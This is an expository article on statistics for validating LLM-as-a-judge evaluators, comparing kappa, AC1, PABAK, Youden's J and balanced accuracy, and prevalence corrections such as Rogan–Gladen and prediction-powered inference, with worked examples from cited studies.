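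The second paradox is that κ can be higher when evaluators use the labels at different rates, even though this is a kind of disagreement and ought to lower it. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare several tables in which two evaluators agree on 60 of 100 cases. If both evaluators say yes to 60 cases, κ is 0.17. If one says yes to 60 and the other to 30, κ is 0.26. Evaluators with such different rates would match less often by chance, so expected agreement falls from 0.52 to 0.46 and the same raw agreement produces a higher κ. In a calibration run, a judge that flags half as many cases as the reference could therefore get a higher κ than a judge that flags the right number and makes just as many errors.

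### Other models of guessing

One alternative, Scott's pi (1955), predates κ. Banerjee et al. (1999) explain in *Beyond kappa* that κ allows the two evaluators to have different rates, whereas pi assumes one underlying rate for both. Expected agreement is then p² + (1 − p)², where p is the average of their two rates for a label. Pi nearly removes the second paradox. It is 0.19 when one evaluator says yes to 60 cases and the other to 30, and 0.17 when both say yes to 60.

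A shared rate is a reasonable assumption about two people who work from the same criteria. It is harder to justify for a judge and a reference, because the reference is supposed to have the right rate and the judge may not. Fleiss' kappa, which studies with three or more labellers often report, makes the same assumption because it extends Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa, to more evaluators.

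Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels. It models guessing as drawing two labels from the pool without putting the first one back, though not putting it back matters only in small samples. For two evaluators who both label all n cases, alpha = pi + (1 − pi) / (2n). Its main advantage is that it accepts any number of evaluators, missing labels and ordered scales.

PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, ignores how often the evaluators used each label. It assumes that a guesser would choose either label half the time, so expected agreement is always 0.50 and the formula simplifies:

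PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1

For the dogs' left eyes, PABAK is 0.77, the same as κ in the rebalanced table. But PABAK only rescales raw agreement, so it always ranks evaluators in the same order and cannot show whether a judge's matches came from favouring the common label.

The most popular recent alternative is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet developed to fix the first paradox. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that evaluators guess on only some cases and are certain and correct on the rest. When they guess, they flip a fair coin, whereas the observer of coloured lights described earlier, who also guesses only some of the time, chooses each colour as often as it really comes up.

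Two guesses of this kind match half the time, and so do a guess and a correct label. Expected agreement is therefore half the share of cases on which at least one evaluator guesses. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from p, the average rate at which the evaluators use one of the labels:

share of cases with a guess ≈ 4p(1 − p)

expected agreement = ½ × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

Gwet reasons that if the behaviour is rare but the evaluators split their labels evenly, many of those labels must be guesses. Evaluators who use one label almost all the time can't have made many 50/50 guesses.

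This estimate is exact if every case truly belongs to the common label and each evaluator independently guesses on a share g of cases. Half of those guesses give the rare label, so p = g/2. At least one evaluator guesses on 1 − (1 − g)² of cases, which equals 4p(1 − p). The formula therefore fits a set in which every rare label is a wrong guess. If both labels are equally common, it gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, which would mean that at least one evaluator guessed on every case.

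### One table, five results

The differences are easiest to see on a single set of labels. Jarmak's two raters agreed on 90 of 100 items and had a κ of 0.44. They both passed 85 items and both failed 5, and each failed another 5 that the other passed.

| Statistic | How the model picks a label by chance | Expected agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's κ | Each rater at their own rate | 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82 | 0.44 |
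| Scott's pi | Both at their average rate | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Drawn from the pool of labels given | 0.819 | 0.45 |
| PABAK | Each label half the time | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | A fair coin, on some cases only | 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18 | 0.88 |

κ and pi are equal because both raters failed ten items. The large gap is between the coefficients that set expected agreement at about 0.82 and the two that set it at 0.50 or lower. On Landis and Koch's scale the same labels would count as "moderate" by κ and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against that comparison. The review accepts that AC1 is less sensitive to uneven labels, but says that the scale is inappropriate for it and that nobody should compare an AC1 value with a κ value.

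After comparing six measures on 14 invented tables, Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend B, a coefficient Bangdiwala devised. B divides the sum of the squared agreement counts by the sum of the products of the two evaluators' totals for each label. κ uses the same products to estimate chance agreement. For Jarmak's table, B is (85² + 5²) / (90 × 90 + 10 × 10) = 0.88. B changes less than κ when one label dominates, but it has the weakness of not being 0 when agreement is at chance level. When two evaluators match on half the cases, as coin flips would, κ, PABAK and AC1 are all 0 and B is 0.25.

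### The reply from kappa's defenders

Defenders of κ say the low value in Jarmak's table is correct. Each rater failed ten items, but only five of those items were the same. A κ of 0.44 is more informative than an AC1 of 0.88 about whether these raters can recognise a failure.

Their best example is a judge that passes everything. Suppose the reference fails 10 of 100 cases. Raw agreement is 0.90, as in Jarmak's table, and κ is 0. The average rate of "pass" is 0.95, so AC1's expected agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095:

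AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89

The judge caught none of the failures, yet its AC1 is slightly higher than the 0.88 of a judge that caught half of them, so choosing between the two by AC1 would mean picking the worse one.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, trace the problem to AC1's formula for chance agreement. If two evaluators label independently and each says yes with probability p, the first says yes and the second no with probability p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which Gwet calls the probability of chance agreement. As the labels become more unbalanced, Cohen's expected agreement rises and 2p(1 − p) falls. With raw agreement held fixed, κ therefore goes down and AC1 goes up.

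Vach and Gerke argue that κ should fall when one label dominates, because the dominant label limits how much two evaluators can disagree. If each says yes to 90% of cases, they can disagree on at most 20%, so a raw agreement of 0.80 is the lowest possible. At that level, κ is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76, which is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. Vach and Gerke say the pressure on researchers to switch to AC1 while keeping the old scale amounts to "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

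They also dispute Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased than κ. Gwet measured bias as the distance from a "true" reliability, but he defined that reliability with the same model of guessing he used to derive AC1. A coefficient built on a different model would naturally be further from it.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the defenders' point. Zec and colleagues conclude that using AC1 might always be appropriate. In their example, three evaluators read 57 clinical trials and recorded whether each had randomised individuals or whole communities. AC1 was 0.88 and κ was 0.04, which Zec and colleagues treat as an artefact.

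The published counts suggest otherwise. The evaluators agreed almost perfectly that most trials had randomised individuals, but they hardly agreed at all about which ones had not. One evaluator used the label "community" four times, one used it six times and one never used it. Raw agreement of 0.84 appears to count the 48 trials on which all three gave the same answer. That answer must have been "individual", the only label one of them used. The ten "community" labels were then spread over the other nine trials, so two evaluators agreed on "community" just once.

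The same evaluators also classified the design of each trial, with a κ of 0.23 and an AC1 of 0.78. Zec and colleagues say the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the usual one. A calibration run should find this kind of problem, and here only κ was low enough to indicate it.

Gwet makes a good case against κ by showing that when two raters are equally accurate on positive and negative cases, prevalence affects κ but not their raw agreement. Two raters who are each right on 95% of positive cases and 95% of negative cases, and whose errors are independent, agree on 90.5% of cases at any prevalence. Their κ is 0.81 when half the cases are positive and 0.14 when 1% are. The raters are equally accurate in both sets, so a low κ may come from the mix of cases rather than from the people or models that labelled them.

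But the labels in the second set really are worse. Among 10,000 cases with 100 positives, each rater would flag 95 positives and 495 negatives, so most flags would be wrong. κ describes how far the labels can be trusted on these cases, but it is a poor measure of how skilled the raters would be on other cases. Much of the argument about the first paradox comes from treating κ as a measure of that general skill. Its dependence on prevalence is also why some researchers prefer to report an evaluator's error rates.

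κ's model of guessing is still unrealistic. A language model that cannot decide may well default to one label, which neither Cohen's model nor Gwet's assumes. But AC1's fault is more dangerous when choosing a judge to detect something rare, because people who see a high AC1 may skip the check of the labels that a low κ would prompt.

### Agreement on each label

Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested a way out in the second of their 1990 papers, which was to report agreement separately for each label. For the positive label the formula is

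2 × both positive / (2 × both positive + disagreements)

and the negative label has the same formula with "both negative" in place of "both positive". In Jarmak's table, agreement on "pass" is 170/180 = 0.94 and agreement on "fail" is 10/20 = 0.50. For the judge that passes everything, the figures are 0.95 and 0.

Calculating these numbers requires no model of guessing, so people who disagree about how to correct for chance can still accept them. Kowalska and colleagues also recommend them, although they want researchers to keep reporting κ and to use other indices only to help interpret it. The two eye specialists had an agreement of 0.94 on "yes" and 0.22 on "no" for the left eyes, against 0.99 and 0.92 for the right. The 0.22 shows that they rarely agreed about which left eyes should rule out breeding. In the rebalanced table both figures are 0.88, so the change in κ from 0.18 to 0.77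 reflects a real difference in how well the specialists agreed on "no".

When one of the two evaluators is the reference, agreement on the positive label equals F1, so it shares F1's limitation of combining misses and false alarms into one number.

It also leaves readers to judge how much agreement to expect. Two raters who each fail 10% of items at random will have an average agreement of about 0.10 on "fail" and 0.90 on "pass". If both of Jarmak's figures are corrected against those baselines, they give the same result:

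Fail: (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.44

Pass: (0.944 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.44

With two labels, applying Cohen's correction to either figure gives κ. Reporting both figures shows what κ alone leaves out.

Some rubrics let an evaluator apply several labels to one case. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories*, treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. A simple average of the resulting κ values fails if nobody used one of the labels, because κ for that label is undefined. They therefore combine the raw and expected agreement across labels, then calculate κ once.

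This method also avoids the pooling problem described earlier, in which a judge that ignored the cases had a pooled κ of 0.80. That judge's raw agreement is 0.90 on each criterion. Moons and Vandervieren calculate expected agreement from the evaluators' average rate, as Scott's pi does, which gives 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 on each criterion. The combined κ is therefore about −0.05, slightly below the 0 expected by chance.

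### A study that leaves kappa out

The first paradox has begun to affect which agreement statistics studies of language-model judges report. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tests whether judges prefer answers that merely look well cited, and whether telling a judge to ignore citations makes it miss real differences in quality. Two people checked the test cases. The paper reports their raw agreement, PABAK and AC1, but omits κ because the sets are skewed by design. One set has 200 pairs of answers meant to be equivalent, so nearly every correct label is "equivalent".

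On that set the annotators agreed on 92% of pairs, with a PABAK of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.918. They both chose "equivalent" for 183 pairs and agreed on a different label for only one. If the other 16 pairs were all disagreements between "equivalent" and another label, κ would be roughly 0.1.

Leaving out that figure is defensible because Zhao and colleagues needed to show that the pairs were equivalent, and 183 out of 200 is good evidence of that. They were not testing whether the annotators could find the exceptions. If a study used the same annotators' labels to test a judge that looks for faulty pairs, the low κ would be the more important number.

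Their argument works less well for the paper's most important set, 100 pairs in which one answer gives a more complete chain of evidence than the other. Both annotators preferred the more complete answer in 91 pairs and agreed on a different label for the other nine. κ would therefore be defined and equal to 1, because uneven labels lower it only when annotators disagree.

The alternatives also involve choices that readers may not notice. The PABAK of 0.84 comes from the formula for two labels, although the annotators could choose between four. Two annotators who guessed uniformly among four labels would agree 25% of the time, and the same correction would give (0.92 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.89. Printing the full table of labels would let readers calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

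### Ordered scales and the choice of weights

Cohen published weighted κ, which gives partial credit for near misses between scores, in 1968. Anyone who uses it has to decide how serious each disagreement is, because the formula replaces the number of disagreements with a total penalty:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two scores, so a two-point difference gets twice the penalty of a one-point difference. With quadratic weights, it gets four times the penalty.

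Suppose a person and two judges, C and D, score 100 answers from 1 to 3, and each of them gives 30 ones, 40 twos and 30 threes. C matches the person on 60 answers and is one point off on the other 40. D matches on 70 but is two points off on the other 30. By chance, a judge with these totals would be one point off on 48 answers and two points off on 18.

| Weights | Penalty expected by chance | Judge C | Judge D |
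|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 + 18 = 66 | 1 − 40/66 = 0.39 | 1 − 30/66 = 0.55 |
| Linear | 48 + 2 × 18 = 84 | 1 − 40/84 = 0.52 | 1 − 60/84 = 0.29 |
| Quadratic | 48 + 4 × 18 = 120 | 1 − 40/120 = 0.67 | 1 − 120/120 = 0 |

D has a higher κ than C without weights, but a lower one with either kind of weights. C's scores are the same each time, yet its κ would count as fair, moderate or substantial on the Landis and Koch scale depending on the weights. Quadratic weights give D a κ of 0 even though it matched the person on 70% of answers. A paper that reports a weighted κ therefore needs to name the weights.

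The weights should reflect how the scores will be used. If an answer passes with a 2 or a 3, confusing a 1 with a 2 changes the outcome but confusing a 2 with a 3 does not. Linear and quadratic weights penalise both mistakes equally. Converting the scores to pass or fail before comparing them would be simpler, and it shows that C gets 20 decisions wrong and D gets 30.

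## The case for reporting error rates instead of agreement

The choice of guessing model matters less when one of the two sets of labels is correct by definition. A calibration run treats the reference labels as correct, so people can count how often a judge misses a violation and how often it raises a false alarm. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that anyone choosing a judge should count these errors. In their view, κ measures how consistently two people label the same items rather than how accurate a judge is. They write that "correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known".

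Error rates also make it easy to spot a judge that passes everything, which is the kind of judge chance correction was invented to detect. Its specificity is 1 and its sensitivity is 0, so the flaw is visible without computing expected agreement.

Two numbers can point in different directions, so Collot and colleagues want a single one for ranking judges. They set three requirements for it. It should not change with the prevalence of violations in the calibration set, it should not depend on which label counts as positive, and it should reflect errors on both labels. Raw agreement fails the first. Precision, the share of flags that are right, fails the first two. F1 ignores the cases that a judge correctly clears. The statistic they settle on is Youden's J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

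J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 0 for a judge that flags violations and clean transcripts at the same rate, 1 for a perfect judge, and negative for one that flags clean transcripts at a higher rate than violations. Collot and colleagues prefer to report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because it looks like an ordinary accuracy score. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so the two always rank judges in the same order. In the invented run of 50 transcripts, judge A has a J of 0.60 and a balanced accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.52 and 0.76 for judge B.

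### How a judge shrinks the difference between two models

The main argument for J comes from what people do with judges. They often want to know which of two models breaks a rule more often, and by how much. If π is the true prevalence of violations in a model's transcripts, the judge flags some true violations and some clean transcripts:

share flagged = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

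Collecting the terms that contain π gives:

share flagged = (1 − specificity) + J × π

The first term is the judge's false alarm rate, and it is the same for both models if the judge treats them alike. It therefore cancels when one model's share is subtracted from the other's:

difference in share flagged = J × true difference

If one model breaks the rule in 40% of its transcripts and another in 30%, judge A flags 34% and 28%, so the true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 6. A judge with a J of 0.30 would show a gap of 3 points, and one with a negative J would put the models in the wrong order.

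### Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of 100,000 scenarios. Each had three judges with randomly drawn error rates and five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one whose flags ranked the most pairs of models correctly. The researchers then checked how often that judge scored best on each metric, calculated on a separate calibration set.

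| Metric used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (average of F1 for the two labels) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

κ was not among the metrics, so the simulation gives no evidence that balanced accuracy chooses better than κ does. The judges are also odd. The researchers drew sensitivity and the false alarm rate independently from the whole range between 0 and 1, so half the judges are worse than chance and seven scenarios in eight contain at least one of them. Accuracy can reward such a judge when violations are rare, because it may still clear most clean transcripts. κ always has the same sign as J, so it would reject these judges too. A team choosing between three competent judges would probably see smaller differences between the metrics. The sample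 sizes are uncertain as well, since the main text gives 800 calibration cases and 200 responses per model, and the appendix gives 2,000 for each.

The paper also compares pairs of judges on two proprietary calibration sets. The first set has 1,000 cases, including 83 safety violations. One judge is more sensitive and the other more cautious. The κ values below follow from the published counts.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | κ | J |
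|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive judge | 63 | 20 | 133 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Cautious judge | 47 | 36 | 69 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The cautious judge scores higher on accuracy, F1 and κ, but Collot and colleagues say it is the wrong choice. For comparing models, however, the two judges are nearly tied. J determines the size of the gap a judge will show, but whether that gap is detectable in a finite sample also depends on random variation in the number of flags. This variation is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of cases flagged. The sensitive judge shows larger gaps, but its counts vary more because it flags 19.6% of cases, against 11.6% for the cautious judge. Dividing J by √(q(1 − q)) gives 1.55 for the sensitive judge and 1.53 for the cautious one.

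In the paper's second example, this calculation reverses the ranking of the two judges. Of 1,000 responses, 200 have the feature that the judges look for. One judge finds 50 of them with 20 false alarms (J = 0.225), and the other finds 40 with none (J = 0.20). The first has the higher balanced accuracy, but it needs about a third more responses than the second to detect a small difference between two models with rates near 20%. J is the right measure of how much a judge shrinks a difference between models, but it is only a rough guide to which judge will rank them correctly.

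### How kappa depends on J and prevalence

κ and J are closely related, and the relation explains why they sometimes disagree. Let π again be the prevalence according to the reference, and q the share that the judge flags. The judge and the reference both say "violation" on a share π × sensitivity of all cases. By chance they would do so on π × q. Substituting the formula for the share flagged gives:

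π × (sensitivity − q) = π(1 − π)J

This is the excess over chance in matches on "violation". The excess in matches on "clean" must be equal, because the totals for each label are fixed. Raw agreement therefore exceeds expected agreement by 2π(1 − π)J, which is the numerator of κ. The denominator, 1 minus expected agreement, is the chance that two independent labels differ:

κ = 2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)]

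If the judge flags exactly the right share of cases, then q = π, the denominator becomes 2π(1 − π), and κ equals J. Otherwise κ also depends on prevalence and on how far the judge's flag rate is from it. An evaluator with judge A's error rates illustrates this at two prevalences:

| Prevalence | Share flagged | Accuracy | κ | J | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34% | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.60 | 82% |
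| 5% | 13% | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 27% |

Accuracy rises, κ falls by almost half and J stays the same. A team that wants to compare models should therefore not reject this judge just because its calibration set happened to contain few violations. The fall in κ matters more to a team that plans to investigate every flag.

J's independence of prevalence also depends on the difficulty of the cases staying the same. Sensitivity and specificity are averages over the positive and negative cases in the set, so they change if those cases become harder. Doubling the number of violations in a calibration set doesn't affect J if the added violations are typical, but lowers it if most of them are borderline.

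Some medical statisticians still see a use for chance correction when the truth is known. Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad (2024), in *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio*, treat κ as a valid way to compare diagnostic tests with a gold standard. They use a version by Helena Kraemer and colleagues that assigns a loss to each miss and each false alarm. (This "weighted kappa" weights the two kinds of error, unlike the statistic of the same name for ordered scores.) The weighted κ is the fraction by which a test reduces expected loss relative to an uninformative test that flags equally often. When the two losses are equal, it is Cohen's κ, as given by the formula above.

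J gives the miss rate and the false alarm rate equal weight, however much harm each error does. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, the first test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and the second has 0.90 and 0.85, so both have a J of 0.75. Among 2,000 transcripts with 100 violations, a judge like the first would miss 20 violations and raise 95 false alarms, while a judge like the second would miss 10 and raise 285. The first is better unless a miss is more than 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a safety team may want very high sensitivity and recommend looking at the separate error rates as well, which is worth doing whenever flags lead to action.

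### Correcting the judge's count

Sensitivity and specificity have a use that κ does not. Anyone who knows them can estimate the true prevalence from the share that a judge flags, by solving the earlier equation for π:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For judge A, it gives:

(0.34 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.40

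The answer matches the reference exactly because the error rates come from the same 50 transcripts, so the correction only becomes useful on new transcripts. If A flags 12% of a new batch, the corrected rate is only 3.3%, since A would flag 10% even if no transcript contained a violation. If A flags 8%, the corrected rate is negative. People usually report that as zero, but it may also mean A's specificity is higher on the new batch than on the calibration set.

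In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend the correction for language-model judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's count and its error rates. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of the human votes for calibration. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time, but they were between 0.18 and 0.27 wide.

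Narrower intervals need many labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 calibration cases are enough for an interval shorter than 0.1 when the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 and marks 30% of responses as correct. That setting is favourable because the corrected rate is exactly 0, so the method cuts off the lower half of the interval, which would contain only impossible negative values. Even so, the paper's interval formula gives a length of about 0.13 at 200 cases. Getting below 0.1 takes about 180 cases of each label, so the published figure may refer to each label separately. For judge A at 40% prevalence, the paper's variance formula gives a requirement of about 560 cases, split evenly between violations and clean transcripts, assuming an unlimited supply of unlabelled transcripts.

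Dividing by J can magnify errors in the estimated specificity and sensitivity. An error in specificity changes the corrected rate by (1 − π) / J times the error, and an error in sensitivity changes it by π / J times the error. At 5% prevalence and a J of 0.60, overestimating specificity by one point raises the corrected rate by about 1.6 points, whereas overestimating sensitivity by one point lowers it by less than 0.1 points. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then deciding how many cases of each label to add. For a rare violation, most of the added cases should be transcripts without the violation.

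A very insensitive judge can make the correction nearly useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, describes a judge that flagged nothing. That judge had found only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If a judge catches 20% of defective transcripts and flags none of 100, the true defect rate could still be as high as 15%.

### Using the human labels directly

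People who have 560 human labels may not need the judge to estimate prevalence. If they had drawn the labelled transcripts at random, they could count the violations directly, and about 370 labels would give an equally narrow interval for judge A's 40%. Lee and colleagues made this comparison for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the same number of human labels used alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected estimate can be better only if J is above about 0.71. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

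The main alternative, prediction-powered inference (PPI), combines the two sources more efficiently. It measures how far the judge's total was off on the labelled cases and adjusts the new total by the same amount:

PPI estimate = share flagged in the new cases − (share flagged in the calibration set − prevalence in the calibration set)

Judge A flagged 34% of a calibration set in which 40% were violations, so PPI adds 6 percentage points to the share A flags in the next set. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels a weight that shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse. If the judge is useless, the estimate is the prevalence of violations among the human labels.

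Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, in large samples, plain PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any judge that is better than chance but imperfect. PPI++ with the best weight does at least as well as plain PPI. Their formulas give these requirements for judge A at 40% prevalence, again with unlimited unlabelled transcripts:

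| Method | Human labels needed for a 95% interval 0.1 wide |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, labels split evenly | about 560 |
| Human labels alone | about 370 |
| PPI | about 270 |
| PPI++ | about 230 |

PPI++ saves about 38% of the labels, the square of the 0.62 correlation between judge A and the reference. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using this way if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and is too poor to use below 0.2. Judge A, at 0.38, falls just short of the 0.4 threshold. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics from fewer than 15 human labels.

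Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They used between 414 and 494 votes for each pair and kept a random tenth as labelled data. PPI++ gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, against 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. An interval 0.76 wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. But about 45 human votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so the judges, whose J values ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, added little if anything here.

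Unlike Rogan–Gladen, PPI assumes that the labelled cases come from the same mix as the new ones. If A's error rates stay the same but the true prevalence falls from 40% to 30%, A flags 28%. Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer, 30%, while PPI still adds its 6 points and gives 34%. Lee and colleagues found the same bias in simulations and prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. A team that can label a random sample of the batch it is studying should use PPI++, because the labelled cases then come from the same mix as the batch. Rogan–Gladen is for teams that must reuse an old calibration set, and it works only if the judge's error rates have not changed since then.

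### When error rates change with the model being judged

A judge's error rates may not carry over from one evaluated model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark has an answer key, so Fiedler knew each model's true accuracy.

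On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was in fact slightly more accurate, by 4.8 percentage points, but most of the estimates pointed the other way:

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +0.048 | |
| Raw judge labels | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
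| Rogan–Gladen, using Qwen's error rates for both | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, using each model's own error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, using each model's own labels | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The second row of estimates is the most worrying, because the correction moved a wrong estimate further from the truth and the corrected interval excludes zero. When both models share one set of error rates, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, which here is −0.127 / 0.382, or about −0.33. Dividing by a positive J cannot change the sign, so a shared correction cannot fix a comparison in which the judge's scores rank the models in the wrong order.

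Using each model's own error rates removes the false confidence but makes the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ estimated the direction of the gap correctly but overstated its size threefold. Fiedler concludes that no estimate deserves much trust when J is this low.

There was no such obvious warning on the mathematics questions. Mistral Large's J values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference between them included zero. The two models' accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction gave a difference of −0.089, with an interval that excluded zero. A calibration set may be too small to detect a difference in error rates that is large enough to produce a false result.

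Defenders of error rates can reply that teams should calibrate the judge separately on each model. Fiedler recommends this, along with reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with intervals. This requires a new set of human labels for every model, which removes much of Rogan–Gladen's advantage over PPI++. Fiedler suggests that a team could go back to sharing labels across a group of models once it has shown that the judge's error rates are stable across that group.

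Teams do not always check whether a judge's error rates hold for the data they apply them to. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, used a judge to decide which of 65,704 pairs of review items were similar. The judge did well on its calibration set, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, but that set contained no pairs in which both items came from human reviewers. The researchers applied the error rates to those pairs anyway and called the assumption that they would hold "plausible but untested".

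It is unclear how often error rates differ as much as they did in biology. Fiedler's judges had an unusually hard task, since they saw neither the model's final answer nor the key, and both models are small. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini's J ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 depending on the models compared, but each estimate used fewer than 50 labels, so some of the variation must be noise. Collot and colleagues list the problem among their limitations, noting evidence that judges favour answers from related models.

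κ offers no protection here. Calculated over both models together, it would hide the difference just as a pooled J would. Calculated separately, it would be roughly 0.09 for Gemma and 0.46 for Qwen, which gives much the same warning as J. What helps is splitting the labels by model, whichever statistic people then report.

A high κ also does not make it safe to treat raw judge labels as data. Arawjo describes a judge that researchers had validated at "substantial agreement" with human raters on held-out cases, but whose scores still produced a highly significant false result. This can easily happen when a judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose two models each break a rule in 40% of transcripts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 for both but a specificity of 0.90 for the first and 0.80 for the second. It will flag about 34% of the first model's transcripts and 40% of the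 second's. With 2,000 transcripts from each model, that gap is nearly four standard errors wide, even though both models break the rule equally often.

### When the reference is wrong or there is no reference

Estimates of sensitivity and specificity depend on accurate reference labels. If people wrongly mark some clean transcripts as violations, a judge that correctly clears them is counted as missing violations. The effect is severe for rare behaviour. With a true prevalence of 5%, a reference that mislabels one clean transcript in 20 will contain almost as many false violations as real ones. A perfect judge would then have a measured sensitivity of 0.51, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would raise its correct prevalence estimate of 5% to 9.75%, the same incorrect prevalence as in the reference labels.

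κ suffers from the same mistakes, and in this example the perfect judge's κ would be about 0.66. Lee and colleagues state openly that they treat human labels as the truth and assume that people have already resolved any disagreement. For subjective criteria, where the reference itself is in dispute, that assumption may be hard to defend.

Error rates have no natural meaning without a reference. When two people label the same transcripts, someone would have to decide whose labels to call correct, and the error rates depend on that choice. Suppose judge A and the reference in the 5% example were instead two people. J would be 0.60 if the second person's labels were treated as correct and 0.25 if the first person's were, but κ would be 0.34 either way. κ can therefore still measure agreement between two labellers with equal standing, which J cannot, although a low value may partly reflect how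 rare one label is. The same holds for two automated judges on transcripts that nobody has labelled.

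## The case for comparing the evaluator with human disagreement

In an error rate, every difference from the reference label counts as the evaluator's mistake. But many reference labels were chosen after two people labelled the same transcript differently and discussed it until one of them gave way. Some researchers therefore think it is unreasonable to expect an evaluator to match every reference label. They compare the evaluator's agreement with people to the agreement people reach among themselves.

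Without knowing how well people agree with each other, we can't tell whether an evaluator's κ is good or bad. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, a study of how chatbots refuse dangerous requests, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried three judges on 50 answers and kept the one that agreed best with two human raters (κ = 0.57 and 0.61). Those values would be excellent if people reached 0.60 with each other on this task, but poor if they reached 0.90. Barmina and colleagues used them only to rank the judges and did not claim that the best one was as reliable as a person.

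### Human agreement as a yardstick

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does compare its evaluator with human disagreement. The benchmark tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or pretending to be human. A judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether each response breaks a particular rule. To check the judge, six people worked in pairs, and each pair labelled 30 of the 90 responses.

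| | Comparisons | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with person | 90 | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| Judge with person | 180 | 86.7% | 0.71 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no label, any judge must disagree with exactly one of them. In the published counts, the pairs of people disagreed on 10 responses, so 10 of the judge's 24 disagreements were unavoidable. The pairs agreed on the other 80 responses, and the judge contradicted both people on seven of these, which accounts for the remaining 14 disagreements and makes those seven the ones to read.

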